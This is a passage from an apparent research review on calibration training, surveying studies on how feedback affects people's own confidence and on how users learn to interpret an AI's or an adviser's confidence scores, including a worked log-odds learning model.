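Stone and Opel trained calibration and discrimination separately on the same material to find out whether they are the same skill. The 84 participants were students who knew little about art history. For each slide of a painting or sculpture, they gave the probability, in steps of ten percentage points, that the work came from the later of two periods. Everyone judged 100 slides, spent about 45 minutes in one of three conditions, and then judged 100 new slides. Half of the slides in each set were hard and half were easy, according to a pilot test, so that the hard–easy effect would not be mistaken for learning.

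The 29 students in the performance-feedback group each got their own calibration graph and two to five minutes of individual explanation, with particular stress on avoiding unwarranted extreme probabilities. The 30 in the environmental-feedback group heard a half-hour lecture on the four periods, took notes on a handout and answered quiz questions on 20 slides they had already judged. The other 25 did an unrelated task.

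| | Graph, before → after | Lecture, before → after | Neither, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, hard slides (points) | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Overconfidence, easy slides (points) | 4.2 → −2.2 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 4.9 → 2.3 |
| Discrimination term, hard slides (higher is better) | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Share right, hard slides | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |

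The graph reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination. The lecture improved discrimination without reducing overconfidence, which became a good deal worse on easy slides. Students who had heard the lecture got about seven percentage points more of the easy slides right, but their average confidence rose by about fourteen. Stone and Opel suspect that the lecture presented its rules too categorically, so students expected to get nearly everything right once they had learned them. That expectation was understandable, since the students did know more than before and had no way to tell how much more.

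The evidence for the graph is weaker than the table suggests when compared with the control group. On the hard slides, the graph group's overconfidence fell by about six points more than the control group's, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05). On the easy slides, the difference was about four points and could have been chance (p = 0.21). The lecture had clearer effects relative to the control group, improving discrimination on the hard slides and raising overconfidence on the easy ones.

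Students who had seen their graph became less overconfident mainly by being more cautious. In the second test, they rarely used 0% or 100%, and most of their judgements fell between 30% and 70%. The lecture and control groups used 0% and 100% more than any other values, and those extreme answers were generally the worst calibrated. The experimenter had explicitly recommended caution, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the graph from the effect of the advice. The students also kept the graph and their notes beside them during the second test, so the study does not show whether they would have remembered what they had learned a month later.

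For the overall quality of the forecasts, the lecture was a better choice than the graph, or at least a reasonable one. On the hard slides, the average Brier score fell from 0.293 to 0.259 with the graph, from 0.287 to 0.233 with the lecture, and from 0.286 to 0.273 with neither. Stone and Opel recommend giving both.

### Feedback after every trial

The studies so far mostly used knowledge questions or forecasts, with a few hundred judgements at most. Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, tested case-by-case feedback under very favourable conditions, with simple stimuli, immediate results and many trials. In two experiments with a total of 518 people, participants saw a grid of 49 letters for half a second, decided whether it held more Xs or more Os, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. About half then saw the word "correct"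 or "wrong", and the rest got no feedback.

In the first experiment, which had 330 trials, feedback made no difference to how well people told the letters apart. It also did not improve how well their confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. The group with feedback scored 1.23 on this and the group without it 1.33, a difference that could easily be chance. The second experiment ran for seven days and 3,500 trials, with 60 people after exclusions. It again found no benefit, and the feedback group did slightly worse on both measures.

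Feedback did affect how people set their overall level of confidence. Among the 200 people who got it in the first experiment, those who were better at the task were also more confident on average (a correlation of 0.27). Among the 194 who did not, skill and confidence were unrelated (0.006). So seeing outcomes can teach people something about their own skill, even without a summary. The effect is small, though, with skill accounting for about 7% of the variation in average confidence among people who got feedback. Because the four ratings did not stand for specific probabilities, the study cannot show whether anyone became less overconfident, only that differences in confidence between people matched differences in skill more closely.

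The benefit also did not carry over to a second task, which all participants did without feedback. This task was nearly identical, except that participants compared red and blue circles. The correlation disappeared in both groups. Feedback made people faster on both tasks but better at judging their own confidence only on the first.

Haddara and Rahnev interpret these results as a change of strategy. People who hear "wrong" too often after confident answers can decide to be less confident, but the feedback doesn't improve their eyesight. One piece of evidence is that feedback reduced people's bias towards one of the two letters within about the first 30 trials, which is faster than one would expect from gradual, automatic learning.

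Haddara and Rahnev also mention two earlier studies that gave feedback on whole blocks of trials. They count Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019) among the experiments in which feedback did not improve perceptual performance. Carpenter and colleagues (2019) reported gains in metacognitive ability, people's capacity to judge their own performance, and those gains held across task domains. Haddara and Rahnev found neither as large a gain nor as broad a one, so feedback on blocks might have an advantage. But Carpenter and colleagues used an adaptive training programme, and none of these studies compared feedback by block with feedback by trial on the same task, so the difference could come from the training programme rather than the feedback format.

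### Weather, bridge and intelligence

Some people are very well calibrated outside the laboratory. Kelly and Mandel name weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, and point out that all three get timely feedback on their judgements. Stone and Opel also mention weather forecasters, but credit their training in calibration, which medicine and clinical psychology mostly don't provide. Both explanations fit the forecasters' record, so we can't tell from it which is right. A rain forecaster states an explicit probability for the same kind of event day after day, sees the result within a day or so, and works for an organisation that cares about the score. Forecasters also weren't assigned to the career at random, and those who were bad at it may have left.

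Bridge offers something closer to a comparison, because players of every skill level get their results within minutes. After the bidding in each deal, one player (the declarer) has to win a certain number of tricks to "make the contract", and a good player has reason to estimate the chance of success before the first card is played. Keren (1987) found that experienced players' estimates were very well calibrated. Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, repeated his test with 190 amateurs at four tournaments in Warsaw, who wrote down 2,318 forecasts. The amateurs were poorly calibrated, as declarers made about 40% of the contracts that players had rated impossible or very unlikely, and only about 75% of those rated certain or almost certain.

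If outcomes alone were enough, playing a couple of dozen deals in an evening should have corrected bridge players' forecasts. One reason it didn't may be that, as Krawczyk and Wilamowski note, players rarely make explicit forecasts, so they have nothing to compare the outcome of a contract with. Lack of effort seems a less likely reason. In two of the four tournaments, three randomly drawn players could win up to 200 złoty (about 46 euros) depending on the accuracy of their forecasts, and the prize made no difference. The researchers concede that the prize may have been too small, or that the players were already trying.

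Some of the amateurs' miscalibration may also be noise. If people's stated probabilities vary randomly around a sensible judgement, the calibration curve flattens, because some of the 95% forecasts are really 75% forecasts with a positive error. Stone and Opel cite researchers who argue that much apparent overconfidence arises this way. The difference between Keren's players and the ones in Warsaw could then be due to steadier judgement, which comes with skill, as much as to anything they learned from feedback. The effect of years of practice is also hard to separate from selection, because players with a poor sense of their chances bid badly, lose, and perhaps give up the game before they count as experienced.

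*Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), another study of bridge players, shows the limits of outcome feedback more clearly. Competitive players predicted their results before each session and got their actual results after it. They knew how good they were relative to others and remembered their past results without bias, yet their predictions were still overconfident. They had an accurate summary of their outcomes but did not use it when they predicted the next session. Perhaps hope caused the error, in which case a better feedback format would not fix it.

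Forecasting tournaments, in which people predict political events over several years and receive scores, give somewhat better evidence for summary feedback. Kelly and Mandel cite Moore and colleagues (2017), who found that forecasters who had taken a training course that included performance feedback were better calibrated, mainly because they were less overconfident. The course included more than feedback, so how much the summary feedback contributed is unknown. People who volunteer to forecast politics for years are also unusual, so the result may not hold for people with no interest in estimating probabilities.

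Kelly and Mandel's study followed 70 Canadian intelligence analysts through a three-to-four-hour commercial course. The course included 100 true-or-false questions and 100 questions that asked for a range wide enough to contain the answer with 90% confidence. After each test, analysts saw the right answers and how their actual results compared with the expected ones. They also learned techniques such as comparing a bet on their own answer with a bet at known odds, and imagining that their answer had turned out wrong and asking why. About a week before the course and a couple of days after it, they answered 20 questions of each type about city populations.

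Before training, the analysts' ranges were too narrow, which is overconfidence, and after training they were better. On the true-or-false questions, the analysts were underconfident before training and more so afterward. Improvement on one type of question was not associated with improvement on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made the analysts less confident in general but no better at telling when they were right. The study had no control group, so practice could account for some of the gain on ranges, but it does not explain why the analysts became more underconfident on the true-or-false questions. Most likely, the course was designed to correct overconfidence and applied that correction to everyone, whether or not they were overconfident.

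Feedback most reliably teaches people to lower their confidence in general. This matches the results for the trainees and experts in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's follow-up, and for the students who avoided 0% and 100% after seeing their graph. Lowering confidence helps people who start out overconfident, which is common, but harms those who don't.

### From one's own confidence to an AI's

Half of an AI user's problem is knowing how often they are right themselves, and research on forecasters applies directly to that half. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested how giving people feedback only on their own confidence affects their reliance on the AI.

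In a first comparison without any AI, 241 people predicted a person's income bracket from a profile, using one of three methods to improve their calibration, or none. The feedback group made 20 extra predictions and saw after each one whether their confidence had been a match, too high or too low. At the end of these they saw their accuracy, their average confidence and a calibration curve in five bins. They then made 20 new predictions without feedback. Their expected calibration error was lower than the control group's. It was also lower for people who had to think of reasons they might be wrong, but not for people who were asked to bet coins on their answers. The control group had the worst calibrated confidence, but rated it as more appropriate than the feedback group and the group that looked for reasons rated theirs.

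In a second comparison, 117 people first answered alone, then saw the advice and confidence of an AI that was right 75% of the time, and then gave a final answer. Those who had been through the feedback session were better calibrated and rejected fewer correct suggestions than the control group, but they followed wrong suggestions about as often. When they and the AI disagreed, they sided more often with whichever was more confident, so they also made more errors on the cases where the AI's confidence was misleading.

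The study doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of feedback. Ma and colleagues combined them because they reasoned that people who see only immediate results remember the latest ones, and that people who see only a summary can't tell which cases went wrong. The bigger weakness is that the feedback group had 20 additional cases with the right answers, and the control group had nothing equivalent. The feedback group was more accurate even before seeing the AI's advice (78% on average, above the AI's 75%), so its members may have rejected fewer correct suggestions partly because they agreed with more of them from the start. The study supports the claim that a short practice session with feedback makes people better partners for an AI, but it doesn't establish that calibration was the cause.

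The research on training forecasters applies only by analogy to learning what an AI's confidence number means, because the user can't change the number and has to interpret it each time.

A forecaster's record goes out of date once she reacts to it, as happened when Benson and Önkal's forecasters changed how they used the scale after getting their reports. An AI does not react to its user's summary, so the table stays accurate until the developer changes the system or the questions change. The students with the calibration graph also show that people can apply a record they keep beside them, and looking up "90% means 80%" takes less judgement than working out how to be less sure. Summary feedback should therefore work at least as well for an AI's confidence as for one's own.

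Case-by-case feedback probably helps users of an AI less than it helps forecasters. A forecaster who was 90% sure and wrong may remember why she was sure, say because a name sounded familiar, and trust that feeling less next time. The user of an AI sees only the question, the answer and the score, and usually has no such reason to revise. On the other hand, users may have less at stake than the bridge players, who were optimistic about themselves, and may find it easier to accept that a machine is less accurate than its scores imply. None of the studies here tests that, and users could just as well give up on an AI too quickly, since they can stop using it more easily than they can stop relying on their own judgment.

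Users should be most wary of the downward shift in confidence. A general warning that AI systems are overconfident leaves them like Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experts, who knew the direction of the usual error but not its size. If a user who is right 75% of the time alone hears such a warning, they might subtract 15 points from every score the AI gives. If the AI is in fact calibrated, the user will treat its 85% answers as 70% answers, reject them all, and get ten fewer right in every hundred of those questions. To avoid this, users need a numerical record of that particular AI's accuracy.

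In most of these studies, neither outcome feedback nor summary feedback taught people to separate their right answers from their wrong ones. Feedback to an AI's user is even more limited, because it cannot change how well the AI's scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The user can only add knowledge that the scores leave out, such as which kinds of question the AI does badly on. Stone and Opel's lecture taught students to tell the periods apart, but the students came away overconfident. Similarly, someone who has just read a list of an AI's typical mistakes could easily overrate their ability to spot the next one, unless they also find out how often they succeed.

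Learning what an AI's confidence means should also transfer poorly. People who learned to judge their own confidence about Xs and Os had to start again with red and blue circles. What an AI's confidence means differs between systems and subjects, so even a perfect learner would need a new record for each.

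## Learning an AI's confidence from immediate outcomes

Outcomes alone rarely taught forecasters how far to trust their own confidence. Li and Steyvers tested whether people can learn from outcomes how far to trust an AI's confidence. They showed 200 people recruited online 50 answers from an unfamiliar AI and told them the result of each one immediately. Participants never saw a summary of the AI's record, so anything they learned about its confidence came from single outcomes.

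### Four versions of one AI

On each trial, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw which colour the AI had picked as the most numerous, along with its confidence to the nearest 10%, and judged whether the AI was correct or wrong. They learned at once whether their judgement was right, and earned a cent for each right one. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence score was the only useful clue. Nobody told participants how often the AI was right or what its confidence scores meant.

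The AI was right half the time for everyone, so a person who always answered "correct" would have scored 50%. Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions, which differed only in how the AI attached scores to its right and wrong answers:

| Version | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
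|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Accuracy rose in all four conditions. Li and Steyvers also split accuracy into a hit rate, the share of the AI's right answers that participants accepted as correct, and a false-alarm rate, the share of its wrong answers that they accepted. With the standard AI, hits rose from 72% to 90% between the first ten trials and the last ten, and false alarms fell from 48% to 18%. With the overconfident AI, false alarms fell from 62% to 19%, while hits ended at 92%. So participants learned to require a higher score before accepting the overconfident AI's answers. Keeping a 50% cut-off would have meant accepting about half of its wrong answers, because the scores on those answers were spread evenly around 50%.

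The result for the standard AI is puzzling because that AI required no such shift. Participants could have been right about 97% of the time from the first trial by accepting every answer with a score above 50% and rejecting the rest. Instead, they started at 62% accuracy and accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, even though a typical wrong answer had a score of 27%. They may have trusted their own impression of the dots, or they may not have realised that an AI could report doubt about the answer it had just given. In either case, much of the 24-point gain came from learning to use the score at all. This learning must also account for some of the 32-point gain with the overconfident AI and the 26-point gain with the underconfident one.

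With the reversed AI, a high score was a bad sign. Participants at first read it as a good one, so they did worse than chance, with 51% hits and 68% false alarms. By the end they averaged 73% hits and 35% false alarms. Li and Steyvers counted people as learners if their accuracy over the last 20 trials exceeded 60%. With the reversed AI, 44% of participants were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% in the other three conditions. If the non-learners were guessing, the learners must have been right about 84% of the time at the end, almost as often as people who had an easier AI. A few of the apparent learners may have been lucky, however, because someone who guesses on 20 trials has a 13% chance of exceeding 60%.

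### A curve with two adjustable parts

Li and Steyvers fitted a model to their data. It assumes that users have in mind a curve that converts any stated confidence into an estimate of the AI's accuracy, and that they adjust this curve after every outcome.

The curve is a straight line when both quantities are in log-odds. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has odds of 4 to 1, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The log-odds of 50% are zero, and those of 20% are −1.39. If $c_t$ is the AI's stated confidence on trial $t$ and $v_t$ is the user's estimate of the chance that the answer is right, the model says

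$$\log\frac{v_t}{1-v_t} = b_t + w_t\,\log\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

Researchers call this a linear-in-log-odds curve and have long used it to describe how people distort probabilities. The intercept $b$ is the user's baseline trust, or how much they believe the AI when it reports 50%. The slope $w$ is their confidence sensitivity, or how much the AI's score affects their belief. A user with $b = 0$ and $w = 1$ takes every score at face value, and one with $w = 0$ ignores the scores. If $w$ is negative, the user trusts the AI less when its score is higher, which is the right way to read the reversed AI.

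The prediction error after each trial is $\delta_t = g_t - v_t$, as in the simple delta rule ($g_t$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), but it now changes two quantities:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \alpha_{b,g_t}\,\delta_t$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_{w,g_t}\,\delta_t\,\log\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

The model has four learning rates $\alpha$, each between 0 and 1, so that baseline trust and sensitivity can change at different speeds, and each can change at a different speed after right and wrong answers. The second equation includes the log-odds of the score, so an outcome at a score of exactly 50% cannot change sensitivity. A wrong answer at 80% lowers sensitivity, while a wrong answer at 20% raises it because the prediction error and the log-odds are both negative, and the AI's low confidence was justified.

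Participants began with an average baseline trust of $b = 0.60$ and an average sensitivity of $w = 0.69$. For the overconfident AI, Li and Steyvers estimated learning rates for baseline trust of 0.29 after a right answer and 0.46 after a wrong one. The corresponding rates for sensitivity were 0.55 and 0.05. Suppose the AI gives an answer with 80% confidence, which is 1.39 in log-odds. The user's estimate is then 0.60 + 0.69 × 1.39 = 1.56 in log-odds, or an 83% probability that the answer is right.

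If the answer turns out to be wrong, the prediction error is 0 − 0.83 = −0.83, and

$$b = 0.60 + 0.46\times(-0.83) = 0.22, \qquad w = 0.69 + 0.05\times(-0.83)\times 1.39 = 0.63$$

If the answer turns out to be right, the prediction error is only 1 − 0.83 = 0.17, and

$$b = 0.60 + 0.29\times 0.17 = 0.65, \qquad w = 0.69 + 0.55\times 0.17\times 1.39 = 0.82$$

Putting the new values back into the curve gives the user's reading of every score, including scores that have not come up yet:

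| Stated confidence | Reading before | After an error at 80% | After a success at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 34% | 38% |
| 50% | 65% | 55% | 66% |
| 80% | 83% | 75% | 86% |

The error shifts the user's reading of 80% answers more than twice as far as the success does, because the user expected a success and learned little from it. The error lowers the whole curve, so the user also trusts the AI's 50% answers less, even though none of them has been wrong. The success makes the curve steeper, raising it at high scores and lowering it at low ones.

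### What the learning rates can and can't explain

Li and Steyvers interpret the unequal learning rates as a sensible strategy of responding most to the outcomes that are most informative about the AI's bias. The pattern for the underconfident AI was roughly the opposite of the one above. The learning rate for baseline trust was higher after right answers (0.51) than after wrong ones (0.14), and the rate for sensitivity was higher after wrong answers (0.49) than after right ones (0.04). The rates were closer to equal for the standard and reversed AIs.

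Participants didn't know which AI they had when the first outcomes arrived, so they could not have known which outcomes would be the most informative. The researchers estimated the learning rates afterwards, separately for each condition, so the rates describe what people did with each AI but don't explain how they came to do it. The data also provide little information about one of the rates, because the overconfident AI's wrong answers clustered around 50% confidence, where the update to sensitivity is close to zero whatever the learning rate.

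Unequal rates would also lead users badly astray with some AIs. Suppose someone with the rates for the overconfident AI used a system that gave every answer 80% confidence and was right 70% of the time. By the two update equations, each right answer raises the log-odds of their estimate by 1.35 times the prediction error (0.29 + 0.55 × 1.39²), while each wrong answer lowers it by only 0.56 times the error (0.46 + 0.05 × 1.39²). Over many trials, the two balance when the estimate averages 85%:

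$$0.7\times 1.35\times(1-0.85) \approx 0.3\times 0.56\times 0.85$$

This user would never discover that the AI was overconfident, and would come to trust its answers slightly more than its own score suggests. If the rates were equal, the user's estimate would average 70%, which is correct. A real person would probably change how they learned when they switched AIs, but the model has no rule for that.

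The model's estimates of where people ended up are more convincing. Confidence sensitivity rose from around 0.5 to between 2.7 and 2.9 with the standard, overconfident and underconfident AIs. Baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 with the underconfident one. The user is undecided at the score where the curve crosses 50%, whose log-odds are $-b/w$. Using the averages above, this cut-off is about 66% for the overconfident AI and 29% for the underconfident one. The ideal cut-offs were 73% and 27%, which Li and Steyvers round to 75% and 25%. So participants had moved most of the way to the ideal cut-offs, but were still somewhat too willing to accept answers from the overconfident AI.

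With the reversed AI, sensitivity fell from 0.59 to −1.2 on average. The learners reached −2.15, and the non-learners ended at 0.01. Both groups started with positive sensitivity, so the non-learners' final value near zero means that they had dropped their initial belief that high confidence is a good sign without adopting the opposite one, and had in effect stopped using the score. Li and Steyvers instead describe them as unable to override that belief. The non-learners' learning rate for sensitivity after a wrong answer was 0.015, compared with 0.50 for the learners, while the two groups updated baseline trust at similar speeds.

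On average, the model correctly predicted participants' choices on 75% of trials. Li and Steyvers compare this with the 50% expected from guessing, which is a weak baseline. A person who simply moved a cut-off up or down after mistakes would make much the same choices, so it may not be possible to tell the two kinds of learner apart from their choices alone.

### How much the scores gave away

People learned quickly partly because the scores were much more informative than they looked. The paper does not calculate how informative, but its stated distributions are enough to do so. Let $x$ be the log-odds of the stated confidence. In the standard condition, the researchers drew $x$ from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a mean of 1 for right answers or −1 for wrong ones. The AI was right half the time, so before anyone sees the score the odds are even. After the score,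 the log-odds that the answer is right are the logarithm of the ratio of the two normal densities:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right}\mid x)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid x)} = \frac{(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2}{2\times 0.5^2} = \frac{4x}{0.5} = 8x$$

The true log-odds are eight times the stated ones, which is the same as raising the stated odds to the eighth power. A score of 60% claims odds of 1.5 to 1. The real odds are 1.5⁸, or about 26 to 1, so answers with a stated confidence of 60% are right about 96% of the time. The same method works for the other three versions, since making the AI overconfident or underconfident only moves the two distributions along the scale:

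| Stated confidence | Standard | Overconfident | Underconfident | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | <1% | <1% | 4% | >99% |
| 30% | <1% | <1% | 77% | >99% |
| 40% | 4% | <1% | >99% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | <1% | >99% | 50% |
| 60% | 96% | <1% | >99% | 4% |
| 70% | >99% | 23% | >99% | <1% |
| 80% | >99% | 96% | >99% | <1% |

(These are shares for exact scores. The experiment rounded scores to the nearest 10% before showing them, which changes the figures by about three points at most.)

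In every version, the answer is nearly always right or nearly always wrong except at one or two scores. Knowing a single number, the cut-off, was enough to get 97% of the trials right, so participants did not need to learn what each score meant as a probability.

The table also shows that the "standard" AI was not calibrated. It was severely underconfident above 50% and overconfident below it, and its expected calibration error was about 0.25, compared with about 0.29 for the overconfident AI. The experiment therefore compared four miscalibrated AIs, and it can't show how people would learn about a calibrated one.

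Learning what real scores mean should take many more outcomes. By the sample-size formula used above, about ten cases are enough to show that answers scored 60% are right 96% of the time, but it takes 137 to show that the earlier AI's 80% answers were right 70% of the time. The standard AI is also unusually good at judging its own answers. On a question with two possible answers, an AI that good could switch to the other answer whenever its confidence fell below 50% and be right about 98% of the time, so it would hardly need a person to check it.

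The high error rate also made learning easier. An AI that is right half the time makes about 25 mistakes in 50 answers, and mistakes show users of an overconfident AI where to put the cut-off. An image classifier in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) was right about 94% of the time, so 50 of its answers would contain about three mistakes. A user would need hundreds of its answers to see as many mistakes as Li and Steyvers's participants saw in 50.

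That paper also fitted the same kind of curve to probability judgements from 300 novices who were deciding whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. The slope was about 0.29 in the first phase, compared with 8 for Li and Steyvers's standard AI. When the novices stated a 90% chance of cancer, the cell was cancerous only about two-thirds of the time. An AI's scores need not be as poor as a novice's guesses, but the comparison shows how far a slope of 8 is from ordinary human confidence.

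### Choices are not beliefs

Li and Steyvers measured "perceived accuracy" as the share of trials on which participants answered "correct" at a given score, and never asked them how accurate they thought the AI was. The model's $v$ is likewise the probability of answering "correct". Both treat a person who accepts four out of five answers scored 80% as believing that 80% of those answers are right.

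People who want the bonus should instead accept every answer that they believe has a 70% chance of being right. Suppose an AI is perfectly calibrated and uses the scores 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% equally often. A user who understands the scores completely will accept all of its answers, so Li and Steyvers's measure would put the user's perceived accuracy at 100% for every score. The average error would then be 25 points, even though the user understands the scores correctly.

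In their experiment, the problem is smaller, because at most scores the true accuracy was close to 0% or 100%, where beliefs and sensible choices coincide. But it still makes the learned slopes harder to interpret. The final sensitivity of 2.7 to 2.9 is about a third of the slope that would match the scores' true accuracy. Participants may have underestimated how informative the scores were, but sharp cut-offs with occasional slips, or cut-offs that drifted from trial to trial, would flatten the curve in the same way. A future version could settle this by asking some participants for a percentage instead of a yes or no.

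Results probably depend on whether researchers ask participants to describe an AI's bias or observe how they respond to it. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of participants recognised that an AI was overconfident, and 29% recognised that one was underconfident. Li and Steyvers's participants adjusted their behaviour without being asked to describe the bias. People can have a good cut-off without being able to say what is wrong with the scores, although the easier signal in Li and Steyvers's study may explain the difference equally well.

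Participants also could not weigh the AI's answer against their own, as ordinary users must, because the dots gave them no basis for forming one. Li and Steyvers acknowledge this limit. They also note that the experiment lasted a single session and always gave results immediately, and that learning would probably be harder if results were late or missing.

### Advisers who say they are sure

Psychologists studied the confidence of human advisers before they turned to AI. Researchers usually simulate the advisers in these experiments to control how often the advice is right, but participants see them as people.

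In the first experiment of Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, 46 volunteers judged which of two boxes held more dots. The program kept adjusting the difficulty so that they were right about 71% of the time. After each answer, they saw one of four advisers and heard her say either that she was sure or that she only thought so, and could then revise their answer. Half of the volunteers heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual trials. Each adviser appeared ten times in each of ten blocks:

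| Adviser | Right when "sure" | Right when she only "thinks" so |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, informative confidence | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Accurate, uninformative confidence | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Inaccurate, informative confidence | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Inaccurate, uninformative confidence | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Pescetelli and Yeung call the advisers in the first and third rows "calibrated", but they varied the advisers' discrimination. They measured it by the chance that a right answer comes with more confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. The two informative advisers scored 0.72 and 0.84, and the uninformative ones scored 0.5. By the same measure, the scores in Li and Steyvers's experiment were above 0.99.

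Even with these weaker signals, volunteers trusted accurate advisers more than inaccurate ones, and informative advisers more than uninformative ones. They also gave more weight to "sure" when it came from an adviser whose confidence was informative. The inaccurate but informative adviser was the most useful of the four, since a person could be right nine times out of ten by following her when she was sure and doing the opposite when she was not. On average, though, volunteers preferred the accurate advisers, so they did not use the confidence signals as fully as they could have.

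Surprisingly, feedback made no reliable difference. Both groups were more influenced by accurate and informative advisers. Outcomes could still be useful, because each group had only 23 people and the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The group with feedback also reliably gave extra weight to "sure" from the informative advisers, which is the part of the task closest to learning what an AI's score means. The group without feedback showed the same tendency, but too weakly to rule out chance.

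People can learn without outcomes because agreement is a clue. If a person is right with probability $a$, an adviser is right with probability $b$, and the two make their errors independently, then on a question with two possible answers they agree with probability

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

With $a = 0.7$, an adviser who is right 80% of the time agrees 62% of the time, and one who is right 60% of the time agrees 54% of the time. A 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an eight-point difference in agreement, so agreement is a weak clue to accuracy. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people strengthen this clue by counting a disagreement against the adviser more heavily when they are surer of their own answer.

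Their second experiment varied accuracy and agreement separately. Another 46 people met advisers who were right either 80% or 60% of the time and agreed with them either 80% or 60% of the time. These advisers expressed no confidence. People who heard the error tone rated accurate advisers as more trustworthy than inaccurate ones, while people without it showed no such preference and trusted whoever agreed with them. One adviser was right only 60% of the time and agreed slightly more often when the volunteer was wrong than when the volunteer was right. Her agreement was a reason to be less confident, but volunteers couldn't have known that without seeing outcomes. Even with feedback, people trusted advisers somewhat more for agreeing with them.

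The effect on behaviour was smaller than the effect on ratings. Accurate advisers influenced final answers whether or not people got feedback, though the result was only borderline significant without it (p = 0.05). Still, the experiment is good evidence for showing people outcomes. When a user shares an AI's misconceptions, the AI will often confirm what the user believed, and only outcomes will reveal that both were wrong.

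### Knowing the record without using it

Li and Steyvers's participants learned to correct for an AI that overstated its confidence. In *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022), people did not make the same kind of correction, even after watching for longer and seeing a summary.

Their 60 participants first watched two fictitious players search for an alien in one of two pictures. On each of 120 trials, both players marked their answer and their confidence on a slider, and the screen then showed where the alien was. Every 30 trials, participants also saw how many answers each player had got right so far and the player's average confidence. They then placed 60 bets without seeing the pictures or the results. The two players disagreed on every bet, and participants chose whose answer to back.

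In one condition, both players were equally accurate, but one was calibrated and the other was underconfident by about 15 points. The best strategy was to back the underconfident player unless the calibrated one was more than 15 points more confident. Participants instead took both players' confidence almost at face value, with a bias of about four points in the wrong direction, towards the calibrated player. The other condition paired a calibrated player with an overconfident one. Participants made no correction on average (0.4 points, where 15 would have been best), though individuals varied widely.

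Lack of evidence can't explain this failure. After 120 trials, an ideal observer would know each player's hit rate to within about four points, which is easily enough to spot a 15-point gap, and the periodic reports stated both figures needed to calculate it. In a control condition where the players were equally confident but one was more accurate, participants adjusted by about 13 points, close to the ideal 15. So they paid attention to accuracy and could use the fact that one player was better, but they failed to use the fact that one player's confidence meant something different.

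Several differences could explain why Li and Steyvers's participants did better. They practised the same decision they were later scored on, and each mistake cost them a cent. Stanciu and Fiser's participants watched others, then had to apply what they had seen to a new kind of choice without seeing further results. Their slider had only verbal labels, such as "Definitely right", so they may not have read it as evenly spaced probabilities. They also had to correct two players' confidence at once and compare the results. The most important difference may be in the confidence scores. Stanciu and Fiser's players became more accurate only gradually as their confidence rose, whereas Li and Steyvers's task had near-certainty on either side of a cut-off. Stanciu and Fiser's experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't vary them one at a time.

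No one seems to have published a direct replication of Li and Steyvers's experiment. The closest recent work is *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), which tested 89 people with seven artificial advisers. Participants judged which direction a cloud of dots was moving, stated their confidence, saw an adviser's answer and confidence, and could then move their answer towards the adviser's. They had 54 trials with each adviser and saw the true direction after every trial.

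The researchers built each adviser from the participant's own record. One had the same accuracy as the participant but was 20 points more confident on average, and another was 20 points less confident. A third was 20 points more accurate than the participant, and a fourth was 20 points less accurate. In another pair, one adviser's confidence was strongly related to whether it was right and the other's was unrelated. The seventh matched the participant on every measure. To measure how much accuracy people were losing, the researchers used a statistical model of an ideal decision-maker, which learned from the same outcomes, to calculate the best final answer on each trial.

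Participants changed how much they relied on an adviser according to its skills, which generally improved their performance, but they still fell well short of the ideal. They gave too much weight to their own answers and confidence, and did not consistently use their general knowledge of an adviser to make the right adjustment on a particular trial. These errors persisted in a second experiment, in which Zonca and colleagues told participants their own attributes and the advisers', so ignorance of those attributes was probably not the main problem.

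This fits Stanciu and Fiser's result better than Li and Steyvers's. People can apparently learn a rule like "accept anything above 70%" from a few dozen outcomes when the scores clearly separate right answers from wrong ones and there is nothing else to consider. They do worse when they have to adjust an adviser's confidence by the right amount and then weigh it against another opinion, as ordinary AI users must on most questions. The comparison is indirect, since the advisers in these studies were simulated people or agents with fixed traits, and none of the studies used the percentage scores of a working AI system.

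The user's own confidence may also change while they learn. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, novices completed 100 trials with immediate feedback, practised with a classifier, and then judged new cells without it. During practice, one group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were underconfident given its 94% accuracy. A second group saw corrected probabilities that matched its accuracy, and a third saw only its yes-or-no predictions.

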